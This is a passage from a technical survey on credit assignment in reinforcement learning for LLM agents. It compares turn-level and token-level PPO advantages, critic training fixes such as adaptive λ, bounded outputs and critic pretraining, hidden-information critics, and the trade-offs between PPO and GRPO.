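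Turn-PPO also left more room to tune the discount factor and λ. On WebShop it worked best with a discount factor of 0.99 and λ = 0.9, while token-level PPO, with its thousands of steps, needed both to be 1. Turn-PPO's settings may not suit much longer trajectories. Over ten turns, the final reward keeps about 35% of its weight in the first turn's advantage. Over 200 turns it keeps practically none, and that advantage would depend entirely on the critic.

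### A result in the other direction

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that turn-level values made their agent worse. Their method, SAO, trains a critic and uses one attempt per task. They applied it to a 30-billion-parameter model that solves competition mathematics problems with a Python tool. The standard version of SAO computes an advantage for every token using GAE, which skips the tool's output and connects the last token of each turn to the first token of the next.

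In July 2026 they published a comparison with two turn-level versions, after 400 training steps each. One version averages the critic's predictions over all the tokens in a turn, and the other uses only the prediction at the last token. Both give every token in the turn the same advantage:

| Critic's value for a turn | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over its tokens | 85.8% | 60.5% |
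| Prediction at its last token | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| None (separate value for each token) | 89.8% | 66.8% |

Hou and colleagues suggest that token-level training gives both models a more detailed signal, which helps them follow the logical steps in a long argument. The smallest gap on AIME, 2.5 points, amounts to less than one of its 30 problems, although each score averages 16 evaluations. The gaps on BeyondAIME are larger. A longer comparison might have been more informative, since SAO pulled clearly ahead of GRPO only after about 400 steps.

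The two sets of experiments differ in many ways:

| | Turn-PPO | SAO comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion active per token |
| Task | Shopping and box-pushing | Competition mathematics with Python |
| Length | About ten actions in WebShop | Up to 128,000 tokens, and up to 50 turns in evaluation |
| Critic's prediction for a turn | Before the policy writes it | At its last token, or averaged over its tokens |
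| Clipping in the main method | Whole turn | Each token |
| Training data | Fresh | Partly stale |

Any of these differences could explain the conflict, but neither paper varies them one at a time, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The best choice may depend on the length of the turns. If a turn is a single click, there is little within it to distinguish, so one advantage is enough. A turn with thousands of tokens of mathematics may contain a mistake, its correction and a useful idea, which should get different advantages.

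Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how a critic's predictions vary between and within turns in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, using 2,048 search-agent trajectories that averaged about eight turns. In the median trajectory, 89.5% of the variance was between turns. That pattern favours turn-level credit for search agents, but the study measured the critic's predictions, not the true chance of success. A critic whose predictions don't respond to important tokens would produce the same pattern.

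Another possibility, perhaps the most important, is where the critic makes its prediction. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the baseline does not depend on the action. A prediction made at the last token of a turn depends on almost the entire action.

Suppose the coding agent has a 30% chance of success before a turn, 90% after a good edit and 10% after a bad one. If an accurate critic predicts before the turn, the baseline is 0.3, so the good edit gets an average advantage of +0.6 and the bad edit gets −0.2. If it predicts at the end of the turn instead, the baseline is 0.9 for the good edit and 0.1 for the bad one, and both average advantages are 0. Training a critic to predict more accurately at the end of the turn therefore shrinks the average advantages toward 0, and the policy learns less from the turn.

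Averaging the predictions over the turn has a weaker form of the same problem. If SAO's software followed the paper's definitions, the comparison may therefore reflect a weakness in these two versions and provide little evidence about Turn-PPO, whose critic predicts before the turn begins.

### The same game with opposite results

Differences in model and task cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because two other papers disagree about Sokoban with the same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which processes images as well as text. Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 59% for token-level PPO and 38% for turn-level PPO. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 35% for token-level PPO and 78% for Turn-PPO when the only task reward is for success, and 29% and 79% with intermediate rewards.

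"Turn-level PPO" refers to different algorithms in these papers. Chen and colleagues followed Li and colleagues in clipping whole turns. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that clips each token and trains the critic on tokens throughout the turn, using a target spread back from the turn's end. Chance may also explain some of the difference in results, since the success rate of token-level PPO varied between their Sokoban runs with a standard deviation of 21 points. Chance is a less convincing explanation for their robot-arm tasks, where token-level PPO averaged 98% and turn-level PPO 25%.

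An experiment by Chen and colleagues on WebShop suggests that the critic's training can decide which unit wins. They kept token-level clipping and changed only the advantages and the critic's targets:

| What the critic learned to predict | Success with token advantages | Success with turn advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the values that the policy's advantages use | 44.8% | 68.0% |
| Both turn and token values | 67.4% | 59.8% |

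Turn-level advantages were far better when the critic was trained for one unit, but token-level advantages were better when it was trained for both. Each figure comes from one trained model and one evaluation, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but recommending either unit without specifying the critic would be risky.

### Combining turns and tokens

VETTA, published in October 2026, uses turn-level advantages to set the average credit for a turn and token-level advantages to distribute it. One critic has two outputs, one for the value at the start of each turn and one for the value before each token. For token j in turn k, the combined advantage is

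$$\hat A_{k,j}=\hat A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\left(\hat A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\right)$$

The bar denotes the average over the turn's tokens, so the term in brackets averages to zero within each turn. The number α controls how much the advantages can differ within a turn. Subtracting the average appears to be important. On WebShop, the success rate was 72.8% with the formula above and 55.0% when Chen and colleagues added the two advantages directly.

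VETTA uses λ = 1 for tokens, so each token-level advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. In the two-turn example, the first turn's three tokens have advantages of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.72, which average about 0.72. If α is 1 and the turn's advantage is 0.35, the tokens get about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.35.

Subtracting the average cancels the final reward, so only the critic's predictions determine how credit is distributed within a turn. Over many attempts, this favours tokens that lead to higher predictions later in the same turn. If those predictions are wrong, the policy trains on the critic's errors.

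VETTA had higher success rates than either single-unit method in Sokoban and in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments:

| Method | Sokoban, reward only for success | Sokoban, intermediate rewards | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-level PPO | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Most of the improvement over token-level PPO comes from working at the turn level, and adding token-level differences contributes 1.5 to 6.8 points. In the household simulator ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 95.5% with VETTA and 94.3% with Turn-PPO. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two layers of the pretrained model, while the critics for the other two methods keep all 28 or 36, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advantages.

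VETTA's results also depend on choosing α separately for each task. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 59.7% to 73.8% on WebShop but lowered it from 91.9% to 79.8% on ALFWorld. With α = 1, VETTA scored below the best competing method on WebShop, which reached 67.4%. A team starting on a new task would have to train several times to find a suitable value.

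Zhang and colleagues propose HyGAE, which instead takes a weighted average of the turn and token advantages. With equal weights, it averaged a 91% success rate across their tasks, compared with 81% for token-level PPO. The most direct evidence about stability comes from their repeated Sokoban runs, in which HyGAE averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 7 points, while token-level PPO averaged 58% with a standard deviation of 21.

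The weights also matter on the robot-arm tasks. Equal weights gave a success rate of 100%, while a turn weight of either 25% or 75% gave 73%, well below the rate for token-level PPO. This irregular pattern suggests that individual runs still vary a good deal.

Ren and colleagues arrived at almost the same formula as VETTA, but they clip whole turns. Their 4-billion-parameter search agent answered 48.1% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, compared with 40.9% for token-level PPO and 43.8% for SAO. The score fell to 41.8% when they removed the differences in advantage between tokens, and to 45.7% when they kept those differences but clipped each token separately. Both the token-level advantages and the turn-level clipping therefore seem to contribute.

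These comparisons used one run per setting, and Ren and colleagues evaluated the best checkpoint from each run. Choosing the best checkpoint can hide a late collapse, so the scores are better evidence of the performance the method can reach than of its reliability.

### One decision per response

*SPPO*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), goes furthest in simplifying the critic's job. Published in April 2026, it treats a complete response to a mathematics problem as a single decision. The critic reads only the problem and predicts the chance of a correct answer. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage:

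$$\hat A=R-V(\text{problem})$$

SPPO still computes and clips a separate importance ratio for each token, so only the critic and the advantage apply to the response as a whole. The method resembles GRPO with a learned baseline, which is why it needs just one attempt per problem.

The rest of the response is ignored because a token-level critic often learned little from it. In the examples that Wang and colleagues examined, the critic's predictions for correct and incorrect solutions stayed close together until near the end, when most of the reasoning was already complete.

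The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens:

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| Token-level PPO | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, eight attempts per problem | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| SPPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |

SPPO scores only about a point higher than GRPO, but Wang and colleagues report that it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. The critic can also be much smaller than the policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's average to 58.6%.

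On 200 problems, the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the policy's success rate. The critic predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. These errors make the gradient noisier but do not bias it, because the prediction depends only on the problem.

Wang and colleagues tested SPPO by training small networks on five simulated control tasks, but did not test it on language agents. Each task gave a reward only at the end, and four lasted up to 1,000 steps. SPPO matched or beat ordinary PPO, which makes a prediction at every step and is the counterpart of token-level PPO in these tasks. SPPO learned to solve Hopper and MountainCar, while ordinary PPO's success rate stayed low. This shows that a single advantage can work over many steps, but the tasks had deterministic transitions and the policies had already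 learned from successful examples.

If a coding agent's whole attempt were one decision, the critic would have to predict success from the bug report alone. It could not adjust for anything that happened later, such as a lucky search result or a misleading summary after compaction. Credit within an attempt would be as coarse as with GRPO. Applying the method to each turn separately would avoid some of these problems, but the critic would again have to predict from the middle of a trajectory.

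## Training the critic

A critic that predicts from the middle of a trajectory has to learn from the same scarce rewards as the policy, and while it learns it can damage the policy in two well-known ways. With a fixed λ below 1, the final reward barely reaches the early tokens, so their advantages consist almost entirely of the critic's predictions. Those predictions are also usually wrong at the start of training.

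### How the final reward fades

Suppose the only reward, R, comes at the end, the discount factor is 1, and the policy writes n more tokens after token t. Collecting the terms of GAE then gives

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{n}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

The weights on R and on the critic's later predictions add up to 1. At λ = 0.95, the value OpenAI Five used, R has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 positions before the end, and the critic's later predictions have the remaining 0.994.

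This would be harmless with an exact critic, because its predictions would rise or fall as soon as an action changed the chance of success. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the bias that an inexact critic introduces into the policy gradient. The bias contains the factor 1 − λ and depends on how strongly the critic's later errors correlate with the policy's earlier choices. At λ = 1 the bias disappears, and the critic's errors only add noise.

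Even a constant error can cause bias. Suppose every prediction is 0.2 too high. At λ = 1, every advantage is 0.2 too low, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. At λ = 0.95, the error in the advantage is −0.2 × 0.95ⁿ for a token followed by n more. This is −0.2 for the token that ends the attempt, but only about −0.001 for a token followed by 100 more. The policy therefore learns to put off the end of the attempt, whether or not this helps with the task. If every prediction is too low by the same amount, the policy learns to stop early.

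### The cold critic

To build a critic, a team usually copies a language model and replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number. This new layer has not yet been trained to predict reward. A team can also start from a reward model used in preference tuning, but such a model is typically trained to score complete responses, while the critic has to evaluate unfinished ones.

*Explained variance* measures how well the critic predicts the reward:

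$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\text{Var}(R-V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a critic no better than a constant guess, and negative for a worse one. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that when λ = 1, the advantage is R − V, the return minus the critic's prediction, so explained variance directly measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages.

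Bai and colleagues wanted to use SAO, the method of Hou and colleagues that needs only one attempt per task, but SAO's pretrained critic is not public. They built a version without it, with a critic copied from the policy. They then trained 4-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, either with a single response or with up to 16 turns and a Python tool. The critic trained alone for 10 steps before the policy updates began:

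| | Single response | Python tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance when policy updates began | About −3 | About −5 |
| Critic's mean squared error at that point | About 0.9 | About 1.5 |
| Step at which explained variance reached 0 | About 30 | About 36 |

An explained variance of −5 means that the variance of the critic's errors was six times that of the rewards. At λ = 1, the advantages would therefore have six times the variance they would have with a constant baseline. A mean squared error of 1.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.2, which is larger than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

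With the Python tool, the policy's training accuracy was already behind at step 25, at about 44% compared with about 55% for a GRPO run that had no critic. The critic's explained variance then rose from about 0.1 at step 50 to about 0.4 at step 200, while the policy caught up.

The cold critic is a convincing explanation for the early deficit in tool use but a weaker one for the single-response run. In that run, the policy kept pace with GRPO until about step 50 and fell behind only afterwards, when the critic's explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that one final reward gives the critic little basis for distinguishing tokens within a solution.

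### The repairs from 2025

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) proposed two fixes for training with PPO on long chains of reasoning. According to *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), these were pretraining the critic and using separate values of λ for the policy and the critic.

In critic pretraining, the policy stays fixed while it generates attempts, and the critic learns to predict their rewards. Researchers disagree on how much of this is necessary. Hou and colleagues called the cold start a major bottleneck and greatly increased the pretraining data, but they gave no scores with and without it. Venkatraman and colleagues used only 20 critic updates before training the policy. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit in a small test but used 15 iterations in larger ones.

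Pretraining can also fit the critic too closely to the initial policy, which soon changes. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest pretraining on attempts by several policies, though they did not test this.

The reason for separate λ values is that the usual target for the critic contains the critic's own earlier predictions:

$$\hat V_t=\hat A_t+V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

If λ is 1, the old predictions cancel and the critic's target is the final reward. If λ is lower, the critic is partly trained to match its own old predictions. At λ = 0.99, Qi and colleagues found that explained variance against this target quickly approached 1, although the policy's training was still unstable. When they set λ to 1 for the critic and kept 0.99 for the policy, the reward rose faster and more steadily. A team that monitors explained variance should therefore calculate it against the rewards the attempts received.

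VAPO, a method that Yue, Yuan and colleagues also published in 2025, combined these repairs with a λ that adapts to the length of the response. For a response of L tokens,

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L},\qquad \lambda^{L}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

The second expression is approximately the weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage, which is the lowest weight for any token in the response. With α = 1.5 it is about 0.51, regardless of length:

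| Setting | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.006 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| λ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | Almost 0 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive, α = 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Very small changes in λ near 1 can matter. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on reasoning tasks of up to 8,192 tokens. The lower value produced clearly higher training rewards, averaged over two runs. It gives the final reward a weight of about 0.4 at the first token of the longest responses. A search that tries only 0.95 and 1 would miss this improvement. They note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, which did much to popularize training without a critic, reported only those two values for long sequences.

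The adaptive formula has a theoretical weakness. L is known only after the attempt ends, so the λ used at each step depends on actions the policy takes later. Bai and colleagues prove that GAE with an exact critic and a fixed λ gives the right gradient on average, but they note that the proof doesn't automatically cover a λ that depends on length.

### Adapting the critic to agents

SAO uses λ = 1 for the critic and the adaptive formula with α = 1.5 for the policy. Hou and colleagues also changed GAE so that it doesn't count the tokens in the environment's replies as steps. Suppose the coding agent runs a search and the sandbox returns 2,000 tokens of code. If GAE counted each of these tokens as a step, the critic would have to predict the reward from the middle of text that the policy did not write. Even at λ = 0.999, those steps would also multiply the weight of the final reward in the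 search command's advantage by about 0.14.

SAO avoids both problems by skipping the reply, a rule called *skip-observation GAE*:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s_{\text{first token of next turn}})-V(s_{\text{last token of this turn}})$$

If the critic's prediction jumps when the matching lines arrive, the last token of the search command gets the credit, and GAE passes most of it back to the command's earlier tokens.

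This filters out only part of the randomness of the environment's feedback, although Hou and colleagues say that it filters the randomness out. The prediction at the start of the next turn still depends on what the environment returned, so if the search finds the right file by luck, the command still gets the credit. Bai and colleagues note that this randomness remains in the temporal-difference term.

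SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic can keep up as the policy changes. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Hou and colleagues found that these layers were the main reason the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's. The remaining layers, which process each position separately, were more stable and continued to train.

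They tested these choices on their mathematics model with the Python tool:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| All the critic's layers trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| No critic, using the average of the last eight rewards on the same problem | 79.8% | 55.3% |

Updating the critic twice helped on both benchmarks, and explained variance was clearly higher after about 400 steps. Freezing the attention layers made a difference of 6.7 points on AIME, or two of its 30 problems, but only 0.3 points on BeyondAIME. The benefit of freezing is therefore less certain, especially as Hou and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

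The table does not include tests of skip-observation GAE or pretraining. Hou and colleagues also trained a coding agent with SAO but did not repeat these comparisons on it.

Another experiment tested how quickly the critic adapts when the goal changes. The reward favoured one writing style, then switched to a second and later a third. After each switch, training rewards recovered faster with SAO's critic than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards and still reflected the previous style.

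### Starting with group comparisons

A team without a pretrained critic can train one before using it to update the policy. At first, Bai and colleagues' method, Li2SAO, samples eight attempts at each task and updates the policy with group-relative advantages, as GRPO does. The critic trains on the same attempts, but its predictions do not yet affect the policy.

During this phase, the critic learns to predict the centred reward, which is the reward minus the group's average. With ordinary targets, the critic could reduce its error just by recognizing which tasks are hard, without learning to tell good attempts from bad ones.

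Li2SAO also excludes from the critic's training any opening tokens shared by attempts with different outcomes, because nothing in those tokens indicates which attempt will succeed. It adds a ranking penalty unless the critic's prediction at the end of a successful attempt is at least 0.1 higher than at the end of a failed attempt at the same task.

The software then checks whether the critic is ready to take over. The critic must explain more than 20% of the variance in the centred rewards and rank more than 65% of success-failure pairs correctly, both measured as running averages. Both conditions must hold for 10 consecutive steps, and the switch cannot happen before step 60. If the critic still fails the test at step 150, the switch happens anyway. Training then changes permanently to one attempt per task, with advantages computed by GAE. The mathematics runs switched at steps 137 and 142.

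This test may be too easy. It checks predictions only at the last token, where the critic has the whole attempt as input, while GAE relies on predictions throughout the attempt. Subtracting the group average also removes information about the task's difficulty, so the right prediction at the start of any task is 0, whether the policy succeeds in 10% or 90% of its attempts. The critic therefore has to learn the missing success rates after the switch. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correct rankings alone don't guarantee good advantage estimates.

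The handover nevertheless worked in the experiments. With the Python tool, average accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 52.2% at step 100, versus 45.4% for the version that used a cold critic from the start. Most of the benefit came early, and by step 500 the scores were 64.6% and 63.2%.

They also trained two 30-billion-parameter coding agents for 200 steps, with limits of 300 turns and a context window of 128,000 tokens. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

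| Training | General model | Coding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.6% | 49.2% |
| Cold critic | 25.4% | 53.2% |
| Li2SAO | 27.2% | 54.2% |
| Li2SAO without centred targets | 26.2% | 53.4% |
| Li2SAO without the ranking penalty | 26.6% | 53.6% |

The version without centred targets also lacks the ranking penalty and trains on the shared tokens. Li2SAO's lead over the cold critic is nine bugs out of 500 for the general model and five for the coding model. The results are in the same direction for both models, but the differences are small, and the comparison includes no repeated training runs.

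### Limiting what the critic can predict

Qi and colleagues found that the 2025 repairs were not always enough. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a warmed-up critic, separate λ values and the adaptive formula, but its score on AIME 2025 stopped improving after 100 steps. Their recipe, BPCO, adds two changes, and the model trained with it scored substantially higher.

One change is to restrict the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. If the reward is always 0 or 1, a prediction of 1.7 must be wrong, but an ordinary output layer can produce it. BPCO passes the layer's output, z, through an arctangent:

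$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\right)$$

An output of 0 maps to the midpoint of the range, and no output can produce a prediction outside it. This limit would have prevented the largest errors that Bai and colleagues measured in cold critics. Venkatraman and colleagues impose a similar limit by using a classification loss to train the critic to predict the probability of success. In early experiments, this loss worked slightly better than squared error.

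To test the limit, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 1 on these problems, so a failure indicates a problem with the training method. They set λ to 0.99 so that the critic's errors would affect the policy. Training was unstable with the ordinary output layer, but the reward approached 1 with the bounded one.

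The other change is to use the advantages without normalizing them. Many PPO implementations subtract each batch's average advantage and divide by the standard deviation. As the policy approaches perfect performance, its advantages should shrink, and so should the updates. But if the standard deviation falls to 0.05, dividing by it makes every advantage 20 times larger, along with any noise in it. Subtracting the average can also turn a small positive advantage into a negative one.

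In the small test, removing this normalization reduced overfitting and had little effect on the training reward. With about 40,000 problems, removing it improved results only modestly.

The best λ in the small test came from the adaptive formula with α = 0.4, which guarantees the final reward a weight of only about 0.08. Learning was faster with a fixed λ of 0.99, but the AIME score later declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. SAO's α of 1.5 may not be the best choice for every task.

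A good critic also did not keep PPO stable by itself. In the small test, PPO collapsed even at λ = 1 until Qi and colleagues replaced its clipping rule. Their experiments covered only single responses, either to mathematics problems or to open-ended prompts where a judge model graded the response, so they don't show how well the recipe works for agents.

### Critics with hidden information

The critic is needed only during training, so it can receive information that the policy will never have. For example, the robot hand's critic received the block's velocity. A coding agent's critic could receive the correct fix, which would let it judge whether the agent is making progress toward a fix without finding one itself.

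Such information adds no bias as a baseline if it is independent of the policy's next token, given the text the policy has as input. Write z for the hidden information. Independence allows the average of the product to split into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\mid s_t\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_t,z)\mid s_t\right]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\mid s_t\right]=0$$

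The second factor is zero for the same reason that an ordinary baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. At λ = 1, the policy gradient is therefore unbiased even if the critic is inaccurate. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors bias the gradient as usual.

For a coding agent, the condition works out as follows:

| Hidden information | Can the agent's next token affect it? | Meets the condition |
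| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct fix or the hidden tests | No | Yes |
| Other attempts at the same bug, with their rewards | No | Yes |
| Later turns of the same attempt | Yes | No |
| Test results for the same attempt | Yes | No |
| The final reward of the same attempt | Yes | No |

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a critic whose inputs may include the last three kinds of information. It presents this "hindsight" as a way to reduce variance and use samples more efficiently.

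But a critic that receives the final reward as input can copy it into its prediction. Accurate predictions would then cancel the advantages, as with a critic that predicts at the end of a turn, and the policy would learn nothing.

An imperfect critic would do less damage. Suppose its prediction is a mixture, wR + (1 − w)V, where V is the true expected reward. At λ = 1, the advantage is then

$$R-\left[wR+(1-w)V\right]=(1-w)(R-V)$$

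If w is the same everywhere, the policy gradient shrinks but keeps its direction. In practice, w would probably vary. If later turns make the effect of a bad edit obvious, the critic can predict the failure accurately, and the edit is penalized only slightly. The policy would therefore learn least from actions whose consequences are easiest to recognize afterwards.

KAT-Coder-V2.5's reward still rose steadily, so hindsight did not prevent learning. But the KwaiKAT team does not discuss this source of bias or compare its critic with one without the extra inputs, so it is unclear whether hindsight helped.

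The same principle affects the order of training steps. A critic that has already trained on an attempt may have memorized its reward, so Venkatraman and colleagues' software calculates the attempt's advantages before adding it to the critic's training data. The critic can train on each attempt twice, because slightly stale data harms it less than it would harm the policy.

### When hidden information helps

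Venkatraman and colleagues used 4-billion-parameter models to test giving the critic hidden information that meets the condition, with two or three runs per setting. The largest gain came in a multi-turn Sudoku task with trajectories of up to 32,768 tokens, where the policy filled in one cell per turn. An ordinary critic did worse than a simple group average, but a critic that received the solved grid did better than both. Without the solved grid, the critic would have to solve much of the puzzle to predict whether a partial solution could still succeed.

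On a task of predicting program inputs and outputs, the critic received three other attempts at the same problem and their rewards. This also helped, which is encouraging for tasks without a reference solution.

A critic that predicts rewards better does not always produce a better policy. In mathematics experiments by Wei and colleagues, a critic with hidden information explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token in one run, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the accuracy of the trained policies differed by at most 0.9 points at every batch size from 16 to 4,096. The two critics performed almost equally well near the start of a response, and the gap grew towards the end, when few decisions remained for it to influence.

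Qi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in open-ended writing tasks, where giving the critic the grading rubric raised explained variance but did not improve the policy. On mathematics, giving the critic the reference answer sped up training, but in the small test the AIME score peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting.

### Judging individual actions

Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts outcomes overall, but training the policy requires knowing which of several possible actions is better. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether PPO's critic can make this comparison in ALFWorld and WebShop. It samples several actions from the same point in a trajectory, continues the attempt several times from each, and checks whether the critic ranks pairs of actions in the same order as their average results.

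The critic's rankings were less accurate when more steps remained. In the third of cases farthest from the end, they were close to random, even though the critic could still predict rewards to some extent. Accuracy generally improved during training, but with setbacks. The problem may well be worse in a 200-turn coding attempt, which is much longer than these tasks.

Their method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic, which predicts the probability that the agent will complete the task. Changes in this probability from one step to the next produce a second advantage, in the same way as GAE. SCALE adds it to the ordinary one:

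$$\hat A_t=\hat A_t^{\text{return}}+\beta c\,\hat A_t^{\text{success}}$$

The number β is fixed, while c measures how reliable the success predictions are in the current batch. It is the product of two scores between 0 and 1: explained variance, and a score that compares the squared error of the predictions with that of always guessing the batch's success rate. If the predictions are right on average, the two scores are equal, so c is the square of explained variance. It is 0.09 for a critic that explains 30% of the variance and 0 for one that explains none. An untrained critic would contribute almost nothing through the second advantage, but its errors would still enter through the first.

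Liu and colleagues report that success rates improved in most settings across five agent benchmarks, by up to 4.1 percentage points. But if a coding agent's only reward is 1 for success and the discount factor is 1, the expected reward equals the probability of success. The second output then gives the critic no new information about the task. Any benefit would have to come from the different loss, the separate λ or the reliability weight.

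## Deciding between a critic and a group of attempts

Training a good critic requires pretraining, its own λ, extra updates and constant checking, and GRPO needs none of these. After DeepSeek-R1 reached strong reasoning performance with GRPO in 2025, most open-source developers stopped using critics. According to Wei and colleagues, these developers wanted to save memory and simplify their software, and they distrusted the critic's predictions. In 2026, however, several teams training long-horizon agents went back to PPO.

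### What each method costs

According to Hou and colleagues, a critic the size of the policy roughly doubles the memory that training needs. It also adds computation, and when λ is below 1, the critic's errors bias the gradient.

GRPO's baseline is an average of real rewards, so it has no such error. If training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average gradient from groups of G attempts is

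$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\left(1-\frac1G\right)g$$

where g is the true policy gradient. With groups of 16, the average gradient has exactly the right direction and 94% of the right length.

GRPO attempts each task several times, so it covers fewer tasks than PPO can with the same number of attempts. With 512 attempts per update, GRPO with groups of 16 covers 32 tasks, while PPO can cover 512. Yang and colleagues describe the critic as providing a baseline that GRPO has to get from repeated attempts.

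GRPO also has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. If 5% of attempts run very long, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one. Yang and colleagues save time in PPO by cancelling the slowest attempts in each batch, but cancelling part of a group would spoil the comparison that GRPO depends on. When generation and training run at the same time, the finished attempts also become stale while they wait.

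Yang and colleagues also object that groups with identical rewards produce no gradient. These groups do waste computation, but the formula above already includes them, so they don't change the average direction.

### Why developers returned to PPO

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It had trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the new tasks ran so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. The team switched to PPO, which uses a critic to evaluate each attempt separately. Hou and colleagues report that their single-attempt method, SAO, was used in GLM-5.2's agent training.

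*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (July 2026) gives the same reason and two others. A critic can use hidden information such as test results, though this brings risks. PPO can also penalize one bad turn, such as a malformed tool call or an edit that breaks working code, without penalizing the whole attempt equally. GRPO could subtract the same penalty from the reward, but that would lower the advantage of every token in the attempt.

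Yang and colleagues trained GRPO first, with the same harness, reward and hardware budget, before they settled on PPO for the reasons above.

These accounts explain why groups became inconvenient, but they don't measure how much a critic helps. Hou and colleagues provide a direct comparison, with 128 attempts per update for both methods and the same rule for discarding tokens with extreme importance ratios:

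| Test | GRPO, 16 tasks with 8 attempts each | SAO, 128 tasks with 1 attempt each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, with Python | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME, with Python | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0% | 29.8% |

The coding model scored 23.0% before training, so SAO improved it by 6.8 points and GRPO by 4.0.

The stability of these runs does not seem to have come from the critic. VAPO, which has a critic, collapsed quickly. GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps without the discarding rule but trained stably with it.

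### Finer credit from groups

Feng and colleagues introduced GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) in 2025 to assign more detailed credit without a critic. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that GiGPO combines GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt with a second advantage for each step. To compute the second one, it looks for an *anchor state*, a situation that occurs in several attempts, and compares the actions the agent took from there.

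Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at the time-zone bug and two succeed. Three of the eight reach a point where the right file is open and the code is still unchanged, and both successes are among them. To keep the arithmetic simple, score each action by the final reward of its attempt, without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Next action from the anchor state | GRPO advantage | GiGPO's step advantage |
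| --- | --- | --- |
| In each of the two successful attempts | +0.75 | +0.33 |
| In the failed attempt | −0.25 | −0.67 |

The step advantage uses a baseline of 2/3, the success rate from that state, instead of 1/4, the success rate from the beginning. The failed attempt was in a good position, so its next action gets a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues note in their TRCA paper that this baseline needs no extra attempts.

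In this example, though, the search that found the right file in the failed attempt still gets a negative advantage, because its score is the final reward of 0. A critic could credit the search for reaching a promising state. GraphGPO, a 2026 method by Cheng and colleagues, is designed to do this without a critic. It joins the attempts into a graph of states and scores each step by its position relative to successful endings.

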